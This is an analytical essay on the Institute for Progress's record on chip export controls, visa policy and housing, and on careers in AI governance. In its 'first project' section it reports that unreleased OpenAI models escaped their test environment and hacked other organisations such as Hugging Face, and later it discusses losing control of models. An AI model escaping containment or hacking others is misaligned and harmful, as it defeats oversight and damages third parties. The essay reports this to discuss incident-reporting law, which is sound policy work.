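The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Normally, when the Commerce Department finds large-scale smuggling or a new military use, it extends the restrictions to more chips or more countries. IFP's submission and a chapter by Tao Burga in the playbook proposed "conditional export controls" instead. The department would still tighten the rules but exempt chips with features that make smuggling or misuse harder. Chipmakers could then sell more abroad by building those features in.

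The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested first tightening an exception that let companies in most countries import up to 1,700 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 without a licence. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could use it to import about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then being built would hold. IFP wanted a much lower limit in countries suspected of smuggling, though firms there could still buy up to 1,700 if the extra chips had safeguards such as a way to check their location. But the exception was part of a Biden-era rule that the Commerce Department abandoned in May 2025, so IFP's proposed change no longer applied.

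The idea of checking where chips are did better. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported that the Action Plan included location verification for advanced chips. The plan left out the main point of conditional controls, which was to offer looser limits in return. IFP supported location checks early, but powerful people also supported them, including Senator Tom Cotton, who had introduced a bill in May to require them.

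IFP also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. The H20 is worse than the H100 for training AI models but about 20 percent faster at running them, because it has more memory bandwidth. IFP proposed a bandwidth limit of two terabytes per second, which was above the best Chinese chip's 1.6 but below the H20's four. In April 2025, a month after the submission, the government began requiring a licence for the H20. It reversed course in July. Members of Congress from both parties had also urged a ban, so IFP would have a weak claim to credit even if the restriction had lasted.

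IFP then analysed sales of newer chips. In October 2025 it published a paper on the B30A, a proposed version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China, and on 7 December another on the older H200. According to a Foreign Affairs summary of the H200 results, which IFP reprinted, American computing capacity in 2026 would be more than ten times China's if no advanced chips were exported to China. With aggressive H200 exports, the summary said, that advantage could fall to single digits or, in some scenarios, disappear.

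On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January to consider such sales case by case. Trump left Blackwell chips out of the deal, which was closer to what IFP wanted, but many China hawks in both parties also opposed selling those chips. IFP lost on the H200 even though the Financial Times also cited the H200 analysis and the White House Council of Economic Advisers cited IFP's research in a report on AI.

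A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to have licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been renting such chips remotely in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. The Institute for Progress had published its paper on increasing America's AI lead only a month earlier, on 19 October. Agencies seldom write a complicated rule that quickly, so a claim of credit would have to rest on earlier work. None of the three export-control recommendations in the March 2025 submission deals with remote access.

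### High-skilled immigration

IFP's record under Trump is worst on immigration, one of the three fields it started with. Its Action Plan submission listed twelve ways to attract and keep AI workers, such as renewing visas inside the United States and adding AI jobs to the list of occupations with a recognised shortage of workers. The Action Plan itself has no immigration measures.

The government uses a lottery to distribute most H-1B visas because employers want far more than the law allows. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security proposed giving better odds to applicants at higher "wage levels". These levels compare a salary only with others in the same occupation and area, and they largely follow seniority, so an experienced worker in a modestly paid IT job can rank above a new PhD who earns much more. In *The “Wage Level” Mirage*, the Institute for Progress argued that the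 change could help outsourcing companies and hurt people trained at American universities. Jeremy Neufeld, IFP's director of immigration policy, and Santi Ruiz, a senior editor, told conservative readers of City Journal that it would defeat the administration's own goals. The department adopted the change in December, largely as proposed.

IFP's alternative is "experience-benchmarked" wages, which would compare a foreign worker's pay with that of similarly experienced people in the same occupation. A senior worker would no longer look well paid just for earning more than beginners. When the Labor Department proposed new rules on minimum pay for H-1B workers in 2026, IFP built a website with every public comment on the proposal, and in July it published a guide to putting its alternative into practice. The guide makes the idea easier to adopt, but it isn't evidence that the department has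 adopted it.

The administration has meanwhile made foreign workers more expensive to hire. Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications in September 2025. Amy Nice, IFP's immigration counsel, warned in the Washington Post about the effects on international students and researchers. A year later the government proposed a $103,000 H-1B fee, and IFP published a guide to its legal basis and likely effects on 4 September 2026. By 12 October IFP was also responding to a proposed $100,000 fee on STEM OPT, the programme that lets foreign science and engineering graduates stay and work for a few years. IFP said this fee would "devastate" the country's most important source of global talent. Both fees were still proposals when IFP responded, so it could still get them changed. In January IFP had itself suggested ending a payroll-tax exemption for many employers of these graduates, a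 much milder charge that would raise $27 billion to $36 billion over ten years.

IFP's founders chose to work on immigration partly because the executive branch could improve the system without Congress. But a hostile administration can use the same powers to make the system more restrictive, and good drafting is little help when the officials in charge want the opposite. IFP succeeded on X-Labs and data centre permits, where the administration already agreed with the general aim.

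### Housing

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law in July 2026, changes federal environmental reviews, offers planning grants to local governments and makes it easier to build modular and manufactured homes. It also restricts purchases of single-family homes by large investors, with an exception for homes built to be rented. IFP says it "successfully argued for a more pro-supply package", but so far no one else has credited it with this. IFP published an analysis of the build-to-rent provision while Congress was considering the bill, and that exception is the most specific change it might have influenced. But homebuilders and investors had an obvious reason to fight for the exception, and IFP doesn't name a lawmaker who changed the text because of its work. The bill also had powerful sponsors in both parties, including Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren.

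| Case | What IFP proposed | What happened | Evidence for IFP's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Labs | 20 independent labs at $10–50 million a year each | NSF launched a smaller, more commercial programme | Strong for the design and name, weaker for the basic idea |
| Data centres on federal land | Fast permits in return for strong security | Faster permits without the security bargain | Weak |
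| Chip location checks | Looser export limits for chips with safeguards | The Action Plan backed the checks but not the looser limits | Moderate to weak |
| H20 chips | A ban on sales to China | A licence requirement in April 2025, reversed in July | Weak, and the change did not last |
| H200 chips | Analysis showing that sales could erase the US lead | Trump allowed sales | A defeat |
| Remote access to chips | No proposal in the March 2025 submission | A licence rule took effect in November 2026 | None without earlier work |
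| H-1B visas | Experience-benchmarked wages instead of wage levels | The government adopted wage levels for the lottery | A defeat on the lottery, with no sign yet of success on minimum pay |
| New visa fees | Opposition to the STEM OPT fee | Still proposals when IFP responded | Too early to judge |
| Housing law | More measures to increase supply | Congress passed a law with several | IFP's word only |

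## Should people entering AI governance copy the model?

Career advisers recommend IFP's publications, and some list it as a place to work, but they don't tell newcomers to imitate the organisation. They mostly recommend the skills of policy entrepreneurship, and they often think a job in government is a better place to use them.

### What the advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, publishes the most detailed guides. The reading list in its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, includes IFP's reports, Kalil's essay on policy entrepreneurship, and Statecraft, a newsletter and podcast in which IFP's Santi Ruiz interviews people about how they got things done in government. *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, which 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, names IFP itself among the key organisations in the field.

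80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* highlights three think tanks: Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. IFP isn't among them, though 80,000 Hours warns that the list is incomplete. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also IFP's largest known funder, so praise from 80,000 Hours is not fully independent evidence that IFP's method works.

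The November guide is cautious about think tanks in general, describing their impact as "lumpy", meaning sometimes very high but sporadic and hard to predict. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, similarly said that most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether government adopts their policies. For junior staff, 80,000 Hours thinks the bigger benefit is usually career capital, the skills, contacts, knowledge and credentials that make a person more useful later. A junior researcher whose boss joins a new administration may also get a job there. But in Washington, three years on a congressional staff is often valued more than three years at a think tank, though starting pay is low and staff work 60 hours a week or more.

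80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one, and uses the opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly dealt with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger threat. AI could change faster than the drug trade did, so someone has to keep adjusting the rules after the think tank that proposed them has moved on to other work. Even so, 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion takes too long. It also thinks a PhD is rarely worth the time for a policy career, especially for people who expect the most important decisions on AI within three to five years.

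### Fellowships and jobs

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) teaches policy entrepreneurship directly. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the results of a six-month, part-time AI safety fellowship that FAS ran with the Aspen Institute. Its six fellows produced six memos, including ones on AI in nuclear command systems and grants to help state governments deal with AI threats. One memo proposed the national centre whose budget estimate now appears alongside IFP's $84 million for CAISI. Another called for more interpretability research about six weeks before the AI Action Plan backed it, but IFP had already asked for this in March, so the timing is little evidence that the memo influenced the plan. FAS doesn't claim that government adopted any of the memos.

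According to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, the fellowship's current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and fellows work about five hours a week for a $5,000 stipend. Each must publish a memo on one problem in frontier AI safety, with a plan for engaging the people who would carry out the solution. FAS wants applicants who have already thought about those people, and it offers an extra $1,000 for the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan. The fellowship is for people with little policy experience, and the short hours let them try the work without leaving a job.

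The Horizon Fellowship is a bigger commitment, placing people in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks for one or two years. Wildeford's 2025 list of openings, *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, gave the fellowship's pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, and its placement rate as 100 percent. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that many fellows later get full-time offers. This is good evidence that the fellowship leads to jobs, but not that fellows make policy better. Fellows should also expect questions about who paid their salaries.

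IFP has also started recruiting technical people for government. The Institute for Progress' *Sourcing & Programs Staff*, a job notice from August 2026, offered $110,000 to $250,000 a year to someone who would find AI experts, show them where government needs their skills, and run dinners, workshops and fellowships. The new hire would join two people already working on talent. If this recruiting works, it could help agencies more than another set of proposals would, since CAISI and similar offices need staff who understand the technology. It would also give IFP more friends in government. IFP has few jobs of its own, but the Institute for Progress' *Shape the Future with Us* invites people who don't see a suitable opening to propose one.

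### A first project

A newcomer can try the method in about a month without moving to Washington. 80,000 Hours suggests summarising a think tank's report and writing a short response, and IFP's August 2026 report includes a good subject for one. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety rules on frontier AI companies, but IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

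The newcomer would first check whether IFP is right by comparing each law's definition of a reportable incident with what happened. They would then write the press release from Kalil's magic laptop exercise, perhaps with the headline "California requires AI companies to report escapes by internal models". Companies in California report major incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the newcomer needs to find out whether that office can widen the definition itself or whether the legislature must amend the law. SB 53 provides for recommended annual updates, which could offer a regular opportunity to seek the change.

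The memo should fit on two pages. It needs the exact words to add to the law, an estimate of the extra work for the office, and a reply to the most likely objection, which is that companies would have to report every minor software fault. An engineer and someone who has worked for a state legislature should read it, and their edits will be more useful than compliments. The newcomer can then send the memo to whoever can make the change and ask for fifteen minutes to discuss it.

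80,000 Hours advises people not to research alone for much longer if they have made little progress and received no good feedback after a month. Some of them will do better with a mentor or in a fellowship. In *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), 80,000 Hours also recommends looking for tangible output in early jobs, and a memo is that kind of output even if nobody adopts it.

### Are narrow measures enough?

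IFP looks for changes that officials can make soon and that few people will fight. If AI could kill a large share of humanity, as some researchers believe, a bigger testing budget and prize competitions may be far too little. IFP's August 2026 essay on slowing AI development is a good test of this approach, because in it IFP considers whether government should take drastic action against the most extreme risks.

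In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take seriously the prospect that AI will soon do most AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. In a simple model by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan are less sure how much this would speed up progress, because computing power or data could run short. They worry that if progress did speed up a lot, people could use AI to design viruses before defences exist, companies could lose control of their models, and one company could gain far too much power.

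Fist and colleagues propose a conditional form of "pacing". Experts would first set thresholds beyond which automated research is too dangerous. If a company crossed one, government would give it incentives to move researchers and computing power into safety work, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or wider use of existing AI. IFP says it is not arguing for this reallocation now. It wants government to prepare, partly because frightened politicians might otherwise choose a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres. Preparation also means building the technology to check how rivals use their chips. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology, and warn that without it "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

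Others want binding limits much sooner. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay calling for a deal among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would then arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present a similar proposal, called Plan A, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Change would still feel fast under Plan A, since only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

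Supporters of binding limits can cite the companies themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, there may be little time left to draft thresholds and then negotiate the consequences of crossing them.

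Better information may not solve the problem either. Clark describes a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms race to develop a technology, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both. When the firms trust each other very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, more transparency can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. The model contains no government, so it can't show that a law or treaty would work, but it gives reason to doubt that disclosure will make companies slow down on their own.

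IFP has a good reply, which is that a slowdown can't be verified without the tools to do it. Chip monitoring and a competent CAISI would help both people who want a treaty next year and people who hope never to need one. Clark compares the current situation to driving a car with an accelerator and no brake, and thinks proposals like IFP's would help build the brake. The main disagreement is about whether to commit to a slowdown before those tools are ready.

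But small measures can also give the false impression that AI risks are under control, which 80,000 Hours warns people in government against. A group that drafts only modest proposals may have nothing adequate ready after a disaster, when politicians will accept much more. Congress, for example, passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Somebody should be drafting the large AI measures now, with the same attention to legal authority and wording that IFP gives to small ones.

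IFP wants to extend America's lead over China to gain time and leverage, but this goal is in tension with the rest of its plan. A reader of the essay objected that extending the lead seems to require more of the frontier research that pacing is supposed to limit. A longer lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but nothing in the essay would make them do so.

### The cost of keeping officials' trust

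People who need access to officials have a reason not to annoy them. IFP's August report could be an example. It supports the transparency rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, but leaves the bill's much broader regulations out of scope. A suspicious reader could conclude that IFP did this to avoid conflict with an administration that dislikes regulation.

A simpler explanation is that IFP's founders set out to speed technology up and its staff may sincerely doubt that broad rules would help. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if government does it badly. IFP has also publicly opposed the Trump administration on chip sales to China and on fees for foreign graduates, which a group that cared only about access would have avoided. But outsiders can't see when someone drops a proposal before writing it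 down because a contact would hate it.

A newcomer can guard against this by writing a private note, before the first meeting, on what government should do if politics were no obstacle. Comparing the note with their proposals a year later would show how far their views had drifted, and whether new evidence or the company of officials had changed them. Someone whose note calls for a treaty or a moratorium may be happier at an advocacy group that can openly demand one. Others can still work on the parts of their plan that today's officials will accept, provided they don't tell people those parts are enough.

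### More advocates or more think tanks?

Some people in AI safety think the field has plenty of research and too few people who take it to politicians, so it has less need for new graduates to write reports. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, a research group, and found that policy advocacy and communication focused on implementation were neglected. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* also describes policy advocacy as particularly important. Several experts have told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may turn out to be useless.

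This counts against conventional think tanks more than against IFP, whose researchers are supposed to spend much of their time persuading officials. Policy entrepreneurship is a kind of advocacy, but it reaches a small number of insiders, while advocacy groups can also get voters to call their senators. A memo may be enough to change a testing programme that nobody opposes, but a law that costs powerful companies money will probably also need public pressure, which IFP's model does little to create.

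New groups also tend to copy the visible parts of a successful think tank, such as its reports and events, although its influence may come from friendships with people in power. IFP's history partly supports this worry. Its founders had already worked at several Washington think tanks and had more than $2 million lined up before the public launch, and their greatest success came at an agency that was already IFP's partner. A group that copied IFP's writing style but had none of these advantages could publish for years without changing anything.

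Still, people can build new contacts. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations are normal for someone breaking into a new part of Washington. Fellows can use FAS's or Horizon's contacts while they build their own, and people who write for IFP's Launch Sequence can use IFP's. For most people, this makes joining an organisation a better choice than founding one. A new group is easier to justify if its founders already know which officials want its help and can explain why no existing group is giving it.

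### Whom it suits, and where

The method suits people who know a technical subject well and are willing to explain it in two pages to someone who doesn't. IFP's Tim Fist, for example, spent four years as a machine learning engineer and led a strategy team at an AI hardware company before moving into policy, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tim Fist*. That experience is useful for writing about chips. The work is a poor fit for people who want to spend years on one hard question, who find networking draining, or who need to know that their efforts did some good.

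Most federal jobs require US citizenship, but many think tanks hire foreigners, and Wildeford's list included posts open to them at RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. 80,000 Hours also warns that working for one political party, or even donating to it, can rule a person out of many jobs with the other.

American states may suit the method better than Washington. 80,000 Hours notes that state legislatures often move faster and have fewer technical experts, so one capable person can make a large difference. But Congress could override state laws on AI, or the White House could weaken them through lawsuits and conditions on federal money, as it set out to do in a December 2025 executive order.

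Outside the United States, the general habits still apply, but much of IFP's specific knowledge doesn't. A British government with a secure majority can usually pass its own bills, so finding a must-pass bill matters less, and convincing the minister and the civil servants who write the draft matters more. In the European Union, the AI Act already gives the Commission's AI Office powers over the largest models, and a well-timed proposal on how to use them would be close to what IFP does with American agencies. Government jobs are just as restricted by nationality. In 2025 the AI Office was hiring EU citizens, and a policy post at the UK AI Security Institute was open only to British nationals. 80,000 Hours lists the Talos fellowship for people who want to work in Europe, and the ERA Cambridge and Pivotal programmes in Britain.
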